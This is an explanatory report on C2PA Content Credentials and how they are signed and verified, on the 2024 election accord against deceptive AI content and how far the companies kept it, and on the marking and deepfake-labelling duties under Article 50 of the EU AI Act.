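# Content provenance in the 2024 election accord and Article 50 of the EU AI Act

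## What are the Content Authenticity Initiative and C2PA, and what does a Content Credential prove?

Content provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and what has happened to it since. Two linked organisations lead efforts to attach this information to files in a form that software can check. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a coalition that Adobe founded in 2019, promotes the use of provenance records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the open technical standard for making them, which is also called C2PA. Records that follow the standard are publicly known as Content Credentials.

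For its first years, C2PA was a voluntary tool for creators and publishers. In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections and named C2PA as one way to mark such content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. Whether C2PA can serve these purposes depends first on what a signed record can prove.

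### Who writes the standard and who promotes it

Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with The New York Times Company and Twitter on 4 November 2019. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) describes an attribution problem in which people could not tell who had altered a piece of content or what they had altered. Adobe wanted creators to be able to identify themselves and show how much they had modified their media. The announcement does not mention generative AI. In the same year, the BBC, CBC Radio-Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times started Project Origin, which, according to C2PA, addressed disinformation in digital news.

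The two efforts came together in C2PA. The metadata organisation Dublin Core reports that Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021 as a Linux Foundation project, and that it released its first specification in January 2022. Adobe originally meant the CAI to develop the industry standard, but C2PA now does that, while the CAI recruits users and publishes free software tools that implement the standard. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, finds that people still often use the names interchangeably.

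C2PA's steering committee includes Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined the committee. Several of these companies run the generators whose output EU law now requires to be marked, and others run the platforms where that output circulates.

Use of the standard is harder to measure. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) wrote that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure looks high, because the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* also gives "more than 6,000" as the CAI's entire membership. A stricter measure is the number of products that have passed C2PA's test programme, which opened in June 2025 and checks whether products follow the standard and meet its security requirements. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment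 Guidance* (2026) reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, with others in a queue. Companies may also use the standard without taking the test, so the real number of implementations is above 54.

### How a generator makes the record

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded high street, and the company behind it supports the C2PA standard, now at version 2.4. Before the user receives the file, the software does the following.

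1. It writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file. One compulsory assertion lists actions. Here it records the action "created", with a field for the type of source that identifies the maker as an AI system. Other assertions can hold a thumbnail or further details.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any string of bytes into a number of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated number, and finding a second file with the same number is practically impossible. The software stores the hash in another compulsory assertion, the hard binding, which ties the record to this exact file. The calculation skips the stretch of the file that will hold the record, because a record cannot contain a hash of itself.
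3. It draws up a claim, a short structure that lists the assertions together with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. The matching public key sits in a certificate of the same kind that secure websites use. A time-stamp from an independent authority can show when the signature existed, so that it stays checkable after the certificate expires.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into one unit, the manifest, and writes that into the image file. Where a format has no room for a manifest, the software can store it elsewhere and link to it.

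"Manifest" and "Content Credential" mean the same thing; the second is the term for non-specialists.

The record is secure because its parts are nested. If *H* is the hash function and *b* is the bytes of the picture, the hard-binding assertion *a* contains *H(b)*, the claim *c* contains *H(a)*, and the signature covers *c*. A forger who repaints part of the flood changes *b*, so *H(b)* no longer matches. The forger can write the new value into *a*, but then *H(a)* in the claim is wrong, and correcting the claim breaks the signature, which only the holder of the private key can replace. The forger can still sign the altered picture with a different key, but the record then points to a different signer.

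### How a viewer's software checks it

A newspaper editor who receives the picture can open it in software that supports the standard, or upload it to the CAI's free checking site. The software verifies the signature with the public key. It follows the certificate back to the authority that issued it and checks whether that authority is on the C2PA Trust List, a register of approved issuers. Then it recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the picture and compares them with the stored values. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) summarizes the procedure as checking whether the hash matches the file and whether the certificate leads to a trusted root.

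C2PA calls a record "valid" if it is intact, whether or not its signer is on the Trust List, and "trusted" if it is intact and its signer is on the list. A stranger who signs with a self-made certificate might therefore produce a "valid" record. If the software finds no record, either the tool that made the file doesn't support C2PA or the record was lost afterwards.

After any edit, the file no longer matches the old hash, so a legitimate edit needs a new record. If the editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a second manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient" and keeps the original's manifest alongside. Later viewers can check the cropped version directly, but the original's bytes are gone, so they have to rely on the program's note that it checked the original on import. If the program doesn't support the standard, the crop is missing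 from the history. According to C2PA's explainer, whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for the unrecorded crop.

### Finding a lost record again

Any change to the hashed data breaks the hard binding, so it fails when a platform shrinks the flood picture to fit a phone screen. Many platforms also discard the manifest altogether. C2PA addresses both problems with soft bindings, which come in two forms. Each is an identifier that survives such changes and leads back to a stored copy of the manifest.

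A watermark is a signal in the pixels or sound that a detector can read but people normally do not notice. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes how the lookup works for one watermark, TrustMark.

Software reads an identifier from the watermark and uses it to fetch the matching manifest from Adobe's store. Software computes a fingerprint from the content itself, without adding anything to the file, and searches a database for a close match, much as a music-recognition app does with a few seconds of a song. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) counted 44 watermarking and 9 fingerprinting methods on C2PA's list in September 2026. C2PA runs no central store of manifests, so a lookup works only if somebody kept a copy and the software has the address of the store that holds it.

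A fingerprint can also closely match the wrong item, and the risk grows with the size of the database. At a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, searching a database of a million items returns a wrong match about once in every ten searches. C2PA (2025) therefore recommends that a person review whatever a fingerprint search returns.

A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one that arrived with its file, because it describes the original, and the copy no longer matches the original's hash. The editor learns that the picture derives from an AI-generated one, but not what other changes somebody may have made. C2PA's rules therefore forbid using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

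Visible labels are a separate matter again, since they address people and not software. The four techniques compare as follows.

| Technique | Where the information sits | Who or what reads it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (the manifest) | In the file, or stored elsewhere and linked | Software that supports the standard | Screenshots and many uploads remove it |
| Watermark | In the pixels or the sound | A detector for that watermark | Holds little data; attackers can sometimes remove or fake it |
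| Fingerprint | In a database | A lookup service | Needs prior registration; can match the wrong item |
| Visible label | On or beside the content | People | Easy to crop out or overlook |

The techniques combine. LinkedIn, for instance, reads the manifest of an uploaded image and shows its users a small "cr" icon.

### What a valid credential establishes

If a check labels the flood picture "trusted", the editor knows who signed the record, what the signer stated, and that nobody has changed the file since, though each of these facts is more limited than it sounds.

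IPTC explains that, under the current rules, hardware or software normally signs the manifest, and publishers do not sign in their own name. The credential on the flood picture therefore identifies the image generator, and the one on a press photograph identifies the camera. A newspaper that wants its name on a picture can add an identity assertion, an extension from a separate group, and sign it with a second certificate.

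The signer does not vouch for everything in the file. C2PA separates the assertions that the signer makes from those that the software gathered from elsewhere. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) gives the example of a GPS location in a photograph's ordinary metadata. The hash may protect that location against later changes, but the signer vouches for it only if it also appears among the signer's own assertions.

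Most importantly, a credential does not show that a statement is true, as C2PA says plainly. Checking software reads what the signer wrote and tests whether anyone has tampered with it, but does not try to detect AI content. If someone uses a C2PA camera to photograph a good print of the flood picture, the new photograph will have a valid credential. Every assertion in that credential could be accurate, because the camera did take that photograph at that moment. A genuine picture of a flood ten years ago also keeps its valid credential when someone posts it as news from this morning. Credentials also depend on the security of the signing key. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva consider forging a manifest computationally infeasible under standard assumptions, but their threat model includes an attacker who compromises a signing key on a budget below $50,000.

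Advice conflicts on how the editor should treat a picture with no credential. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust such media, and adds that nobody should judge a file merely by whether it uses the technology. C2PA's deployment guidance tells readers to treat content with missing credentials cautiously, and IPTC hopes that absence will one day be a warning in itself. The explainer's advice is better for now, because a missing credential is informative only if an honest file would probably have had one, and most cameras, programs and websites do not yet make that likely. The picture may be human-made, generated by an AI tool that adds no credential, or a file that lost its credential in an upload.

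### Certifying the real and marking the synthetic

The CAI says its purpose is still to ensure that people can tell authentic media from generated or manipulated content, and it insists that this mission did not come from regulation. France Télévisions uses the C2PA standard for this purpose when it signs its daily news broadcast. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft use the standard for nearly the opposite purpose when they attach credentials to AI-generated content, which is the use that the EU's marking duty concerns.

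Signed news and labelled synthetic pictures use the same file format, but the incentives to keep the record differ. A broadcaster that signs its news wants the record to survive, and if it is lost, the footage is no worse off than unsigned footage. With a synthetic picture, someone who means to deceive has the most reason to remove the record and can do so by taking a screenshot. The fake then looks like any other file without a credential. IPTC calls C2PA metadata "removable by design", for the sake of compatibility and user control. That design is sensible for voluntary certificates but awkward for a compulsory mark.

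This is why watermarks, which stay in the content when the metadata is lost, matter more for marking than for certifying. But someone could put a fake AI watermark on a genuine photograph, of police violence for instance, and give others a reason to dismiss the photograph.

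## What did the 2024 election accord promise, and was it kept?

Technology companies announced the voluntary Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections (the Accord) at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year. Several large signatories built provenance records into their products during 2024. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether the companies kept their other promises, because the Accord did not require them to report in a form that others could check.

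### What counted as deceptive, and who signed

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) applies to convincing images, video and audio made with AI. Such material counts as deceptive election content if it misrepresents how a candidate, election official or other key figure looks, sounds or behaves, or if it misinforms voters about the time, place or method of lawful voting. The definition excludes text and misleading edits made without AI. It would also exclude an AI-generated picture of a flooded high street, even one used to attack a government's record, because the picture shows no candidate and gives no voting information.

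The promises applied to large, publicly accessible generators, to open models and to large social or publishing platforms. They did not cover models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok sent executives to the launch, and twelve other companies, including X, also signed, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery*. The Munich Security Conference now lists 27 signatories. Some make AI generators, such as Stability AI and the voice company ElevenLabs, and some run platforms, such as Snap. Others have a less direct connection to the problem, such as Arm, which designs processors, and NetApp, which sells data storage.

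The signatories set themselves seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. To pursue these, they promised to:

1. develop and implement technology that reduces the risks, including provenance technology;
2. assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content;
3. seek to detect such content on their platforms;
4. seek to deal appropriately with what they detect, while safeguarding satire and political expression;
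5. share good practice, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals;
6. tell the public how they deal with such content;
7. keep consulting civil society groups and academics;
8. support public awareness, for instance through education campaigns.

### How much the provenance clause required

Provenance comes under the accord's first commitment. The companies promised to support new technology for identifying realistic AI-generated images or certifying authentic content, and to keep investing in provenance for audio, video and images. They also promised to work toward attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate", to the realistic media that people make with their models.

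The accord mentions the C2PA standard only as an example of a provenance method, alongside SynthID, Google's watermark. The supporting work "could include but is not limited to" building classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether content is AI-generated, or provenance methods such as signed metadata and watermarks. A company could therefore do the kind of work described by building a classifier, without signing any files.

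The promise about machine-readable information is the closest to the marking duty the EU later imposed, but it is much weaker. A company that had marked nothing by the end of the year could still say it was working toward marking, and the words "as appropriate" let each company decide which content to mark. The signatories also acknowledged that "all such solutions have limitations", which was accurate but meant that a mark that failed would not put anyone in breach.

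The commitments ran "through 2024", so they covered the US presidential election that November but not the German federal election of February 2025. The companies named no body to hear complaints, no penalty for falling short and no deadline for a report.

Critics objected to this at once. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* called voluntary promises inadequate and urged human review, labelling and enforcement. The Brennan Center (2024), a US law and policy institute, noted that half of the companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and that nobody could judge how far they had kept them. It also criticised the accord for not covering text, said C2PA marks could be removed in seconds, and argued that Meta and Stability AI were undermining their own pledge by distributing open models that anyone could misuse. It wanted monthly reports with figures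 for staff, spending and removed content.

Defenders replied that no single company, government or civil society group could handle the problem alone. That is a good reason for companies to act together, but it does not explain why they could not also agree on what to report. The Brennan Center agreed that the Accord could make a real difference if the companies followed through.

### What the companies said they had done

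The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), published in September, contains the signatories' accounts of their work since February. Adobe wrote that it applied Content Credentials to images from Firefly, its image generator, and had helped the US party conventions add verifiable attribution to official campaign materials. It had also released a free video player that displays credentials, and said it had helped the CAI grow to more than 3,300 members.

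OpenAI reported that it had begun adding C2PA metadata to every image users created or edited with DALL·E 3, its image model at the time. It had joined C2PA's steering committee in May, built watermarking into an unreleased voice model, and given some researchers and journalism groups a classifier for DALL·E 3 images. It also took measures unrelated to provenance, such as training its systems to refuse requests for images of real people and banning the use of its tools for political campaigning.

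TikTok said that in May it had become the first social media or video-sharing platform to start using Content Credentials. It read them on uploaded images and videos to label AI-generated content, and had begun attaching them to content made on TikTok. More than 37 million creators had used its tool for labelling their own AI content.

OpenAI's and TikTok's measures complement each other, since a platform can label what a generator has signed if the manifest is still attached. TikTok did not report how many labels came from credentials. The 37 million are people who chose to disclose, which someone trying to deceive voters is unlikely to do.

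It is also unclear how much of this work the Accord caused. Adobe had been promoting provenance since 2019, and OpenAI said only that it started adding metadata to DALL·E 3 images "earlier this year". The Munich Security Conference describes the Accord as building on work the companies had already started.

### What an independent review could establish

A year after the launch, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared what the signatories had reported with what they had promised. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, the September progress update, and a request from the Brennan Center that December. Reviewers rated each company on each commitment and kept its best rating from the three. They left out commitments that could not reasonably apply to a company, such as content policies for Arm.

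About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half contributed to the progress update, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded every time, while NetApp never did. The Brennan Center (2025) also published the ratings for each company.

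| Commitment | Adobe | Microsoft | Meta | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology, including provenance | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Assessing models | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| 3. Detection | Partly met | Met | Met | Met |
| 4. Dealing with detected content | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| 5. Cross-industry work | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| 6. Transparency | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Not met |
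| 7. Civil society | Met | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Not met |

These ratings describe what companies reported, which may differ from what they did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) says in its appendix that it accepted every claim as truthful and did not check it against outside information. A "not met" rating usually means that the company reported nothing about the commitment. In 65.5 percent of cases the company had filed no report, and in the rest its report skipped the commitment. Adobe's "not met" for assessing models, for instance, means that it disclosed no assessments, though it may have carried some out.

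Even the companies that replied were often vague. X assured Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific mechanism. The Brennan Center concluded that outsiders often could not verify progress because the signatories had not agreed on common measures or an independent audit. It proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a shared fund for audits.

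The technology commitment has the best record, probably because people outside the companies could see the results. For example, anyone can check whether an image from DALL·E 3 carries a manifest, but only OpenAI knows what risk assessments it ran.

### Deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections

AI fakes appeared in 2024. In January, before the Accord, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) lists deepfake videos of politicians endorsing their opponents, hundreds of unreliable AI-generated news sites, and disputes over whether recordings were authentic. US intelligence agencies found that Russia and Iran had used generative AI in attempts to interfere. Yet the Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the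 result of any major election.

These examples show that deceptive content existed but not how common it was. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 US campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). That is close to nothing by the standards of US campaigns. But the figure covers only paid ads that the researchers could identify as AI-made, so we can learn little from it about robocalls, ordinary social media posts or foreign influence operations.

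Even a complete and low count would not show that the Accord had worked. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, gave some credit to safeguards, but also to legislation and the attention of governments, researchers and the public. Some of the safeguards were also older than the Accord. Meta had required political advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or digitally altered content since January 2024, a month before the signing.

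Campaigns may also have had little interest in the technology yet. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new tools slowly because they worry about ethics and how their supporters will react. Counts of deceptive content are also biased, because researchers are most likely to miss the most convincing fakes.

A fair test would compare how deceptive content from the signatories' tools changed after February 2024 with how such content from other companies' tools changed over the same period. The signatories were best placed to supply the data on their own tools, but they had not promised to publish it.

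### The end of the Accord

The signatories do not appear to have renewed the Accord. Just Security wrote in February 2025 that its one-year term was ending and urged the companies to continue the work. That month the Munich Security Conference helped hold a roundtable on the Accord and the future of AI and elections, but its account mentions no new agreement.

Later appeals also suggest that nothing replaced it. In March, Warner (2026) wrote to technology companies again, including non-signatories such as Bluesky and Canva, and asked for public commitments before the US midterms in November. He wanted AI companies to attach content credentials and platforms to screen uploads for them. In June, 24 organisations signed Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), which asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the Accord's measures for future elections. The organisations also complained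 that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half.

By 2026, companies were making separate statements. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found election plans from those three companies and Meta, but no update from Microsoft, which had made several commitments before the 2024 vote.

The provenance work continued after the Accord ended. OpenAI has since added both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark to its generated media, and offered a public tool to check images for them. In 2024, the Brennan Center hoped Google would share SynthID with the other signatories, and Google has now done so with OpenAI.

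### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Spending on AI-made political ads rose sharply in 2026. By May the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 such ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By 11 October it had found 220, with more than $137 million spent. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

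*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 27 percent of the 220 ads found by October carried an AI disclaimer. The true share is probably lower, because ads that disclose their use of AI are easier to find. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers found ads through news reports, their own monitoring and searches for AI disclaimers.

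No federal law requires such a disclaimer. Greenwood counts 30 states that require one in some form, but Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported in September that state laws had not stopped campaigns from omitting it. Not every omission breaks a state law. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the most common type of state law applies to deepfakes, while some of the ads used AI only to replace stock footage such as a handshake.

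The Accord would not have covered the handshake either, because the handshake deceives nobody about a candidate. An ad from the Texas Senate race is a harder case. The Republican, Ken Paxton, ran an ad that showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico called it a lie. Under the Accord, a platform would have had to decide whether the video was convincing enough to count as deceptive and whether to protect it as satire. Paxton's campaign would have had no obligations under the Accord, because only technology companies had signed it.

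AI tools had become better and easier to use since 2024, and campaigns had had time to get used to them, so the growth in these ads should not be blamed on the Accord's expiry. The Wesleyan researchers counted notices that viewers can see or hear, so the missing disclaimers don't show that generators had stopped marking their output. An ad without a disclaimer may still have a manifest in its original file, but that doesn't help someone who sees the ad on broadcast television.

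## What does Article 50 require, of whom and from when?

Article 50 of the AI Act has separate rules for machine-readable marks and for labels that people can see. Article 50(2) obliges providers, the companies that put generative AI systems on the market, to mark the output so that software can detect it, for example when a platform receives the file. Article 50(4) obliges deployers, who use such systems professionally, to label deepfakes and some text for viewers and readers. Article 50 also has rules on chatbots and emotion recognition, which have little to do with provenance.

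The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026, "the Guidelines") give the fullest official account of both duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means.

### The provider's duty to mark

Providers must ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty covers audio, images, video and text, including work that mixes AI output with human material. A video with sound needs marks for both the picture and the sound.

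Article 50 applies whether or not the provider charges for the system, and it does not exempt open-source systems. Companies outside the EU must comply if people use the output in the EU. A start-up that builds an image app on another firm's model may rely on marks the model already adds, but it must show that they are good enough.

"Machine-readable" means that software can find and extract the mark without human help, so a caption in the corner of a picture is not enough. The law does not prescribe a technique, but its preamble mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of provenance, logging and fingerprints. The European Commission adds that providers need not record a file's history. The mark only has to show that AI made or changed the content, which is much less than a Content Credential can hold.

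Because marks must be "detectable", the provider must also make a detector available to people who may come across the content, and the detector must give a result they can understand. A mark that only the provider can read does not satisfy the law. The Commission wants providers to use publicly available standard detectors that any third party can implement, but lets them offer their own where no such standard exists yet, as with watermarks.

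Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by the time of first exposure. For marks, the Commission interprets this as the moment when someone opens a detector to check the content. This reading is lenient, because a voter who has no suspicions about a video will never see the detector's result.

The marks and detectors together must have four qualities, which the European Commission defines as follows.

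- **Effective:** the provider's solution can find its own marks and lets people distinguish its output from other content.
- **Reliable:** it identifies that output accurately under normal conditions, across the variety of content the system makes.
- **Robust:** it still does so after common alterations and after deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** it works with other companies' systems, whichever marking techniques they use.

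Providers must do all this only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Feasibility depends on the available technology, not on the provider's budget. The state of the art means methods that the field accepts as good practice, so a provider need not adopt experimental methods but must keep up as practice improves. Cost matters where spending more would achieve little. For instance, a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car may use metadata alone. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) warns that cost by itself does not exempt anyone.

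Text watermarks are an example of why the law needs these qualifiers. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, cite an earlier proof that no text watermark can withstand every attacker who can repeatedly alter the text and check its quality. Ordinary editing also weakens the signal. In a common type of watermark, the signal at each token (a word or part of one) depends on that token and the *h* tokens before it. If an editor replaces a random share *δ* of the tokens, only (1 − *δ*)^(*h*+1) of the signal remains. With *h* = 4 and a tenth of the tokens replaced, 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, remains.

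The detector cannot identify which parts of the text survived editing, so the amount of text it needs grows with the inverse square of the surviving share. Here it needs about 2.9 times as much. In Delbianco and colleagues' simulation, passages of around 200 tokens could be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing. They conclude that the law requires an adequate system but not a definite answer about every output.

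### What providers may leave unmarked

Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Correcting grammar, removing noise or red-eye, blurring faces and turning a black-and-white picture into colour all qualify. Summarising a text does not, and neither does swapping a face, cloning a voice or removing a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning. If one program does both kinds of work, only the standard edits can go unmarked.

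AI translations also count as standard editing. Faegre Drinker notes that the Commission added this after its May draft. This is generous, because every sentence of a translation is new and a bad translation can change the meaning.

The Commission puts several other outputs outside the marking duty:

- source code, including comments that form part of it;
- very short outputs, such as image captions and interface labels;
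- messages that only machines read;
- intermediate material in film, game or advertising production, though the final product needs a mark;
- strictly technical business output that stays with a limited group of professionals inside the organisations concerned;
- live content that nobody records, such as scenes in a video game, if marking is not feasible and users know that AI makes it.

None of these is among the Article's three exceptions. The Commission derives them from proportionality and from the law's purpose of protecting people from deception. A court could disagree, so a provider that relies on them takes some legal risk.

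### The deployer's duty to label

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles an existing person, place, object, entity or event and that people are likely to mistake for genuine or true. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone.

The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic AI picture of a flooded high street could therefore be a deepfake even if there is no such street. The 2024 Accord did not cover such a picture. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because nobody would believe it. The broad reading serves the law's purpose, but it goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a court might prefer a narrower one.

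People must be able to see or hear the label without using any tool, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark or hide the notice in a menu or the terms of use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (the Code) offers an EU icon in three variants, but deployers may design their own labels instead. For audio, they can use a spoken notice.

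Satire, art and fiction get a lighter rule if their satirical or artistic character is evident to the audience. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) suggests the end credits, for example. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies.

Deployers must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. This requirement covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

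An exception applies to text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spell-check is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system substantially rewrites the text after the editor has approved it.

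### An AI-made campaign video

Suppose an advertising agency in an EU country uses a commercial AI generator to make a realistic video of a candidate giving a speech she never gave, and posts it on a social platform shortly before an election. The video would almost certainly count as a deepfake, because the European Commission's examples of deepfakes include an AI-generated video of someone resembling a politician making a speech. Article 50 would divide the obligations as follows.

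| Who | What Article 50 requires |
|---|---|
| The company behind the generator | Mark the picture and sound, and make a detector available |
| The agency | Label the video so that viewers notice it when they first see the video |
| The agency's employees | Nothing separately, since the agency is the deployer |
| The campaign that ordered the video | Nothing, if it did not decide or control whether and how the agency used AI |
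| The platform | Nothing, if it only distributes the video |
| A private individual who makes a similar video for personal, non-professional reasons | Nothing, but the generator's provider must still mark it |

Having an editor approve the video does not exempt the agency from labelling it, because the editorial exception covers only text. A notice at the start may not be enough. If viewers are likely to join partway through, the agency should repeat the notice later where possible.

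The rules are weak on campaigns that order videos from an agency. A campaign that leaves the agency to decide how to make a video has no labelling duty, although it benefits most from the video. If it tells the agency to use AI to imitate the candidate, it probably becomes a deployer, like the agency.

Article 50 also requires less of platforms than they promised under the Accord, whose signatories said they would seek to detect deceptive election content. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 does not require it. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and marks can help them do that.

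Ken Paxton's ad about James Talarico in the Texas Senate race would raise fewer difficulties under Article 50 than under the Accord. Article 50 requires some disclosure even for an evidently satirical deepfake, so the only dispute would be about the form of the disclosure. The Commission also says that deployers outside the EU may have to comply if they post deepfakes on the globally accessible internet. Read literally, that could include American campaign ads, though a European regulator seems very unlikely to pursue one.

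### When the duties began

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before that day had until 2 December to start marking, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July, which amended the AI Act. This extension applied only to marking under Article 50(2), as Delbianco and colleagues explain, so deployers have had to label deepfakes since August.

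Older content is largely exempt. If the agency generated its video in July 2026, it can publish it today without a label. For text on matters of public interest, however, the publication date counts, so an unreviewed article that AI wrote in July needs a label if it is published now. Faegre Drinker notes that the Commission did not settle on the generation date for images, audio and video until the final Guidelines. This choice spares companies from searching their archives, but it lets old deepfakes go unlabelled, and outsiders may struggle to prove when a video was made.

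On 20 July, the European Commission approved the draft Guidelines but did not formally adopt them, as its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) shows. Formal adoption was to follow once all the translations were ready, and the Guidelines would apply only from then. Several commentators, including the law firm Stephenson Harwood in its *EU AI Act Update*, wrote that the Commission had adopted them on 20 July.

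The European Commission seems to have formally adopted the Guidelines. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in more than twenty languages, but gives no date for formal adoption. The exact date matters little, because the duties come from the AI Act and the Guidelines are not binding.

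### Who enforces Article 50

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow EU rules, enforce most of Article 50. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. In the campaign example, the AI Office might handle the missing mark while a national authority handles the agency's missing label. Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected violation, and authorities can act without a complaint.

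The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while a small agency with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000.

These are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was deliberate. Labelling illegal content does not make it legal. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

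The Polish magazine iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on 2 December that the new marking duties had taken effect. On the same day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that Poland's AI office had started work on 28 October and could inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and impose fines. 凤凰网 calls it the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. If so, Article 50 had applied for nearly three months before any member state had such a body.

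The same report says that the EU is still working on common technical standards for marking and detection. No authority appears to have announced a fine or an investigation over unmarked content in the first days after the deadline. This is weak evidence about compliance, since regulators would hardly have had time to examine a system and hear its provider.

### What signing the Code does for a company

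Companies can use the Code to show that they comply. Six independent experts drafted it over three rounds of consultation, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026 and judged it adequate on 8 July. The AI Board, which represents the member states, gave its backing the next day.

The first section is for providers and the second for deployers. A company may sign either or both, but must accept every commitment in any section it signs. The provider section generally calls for signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

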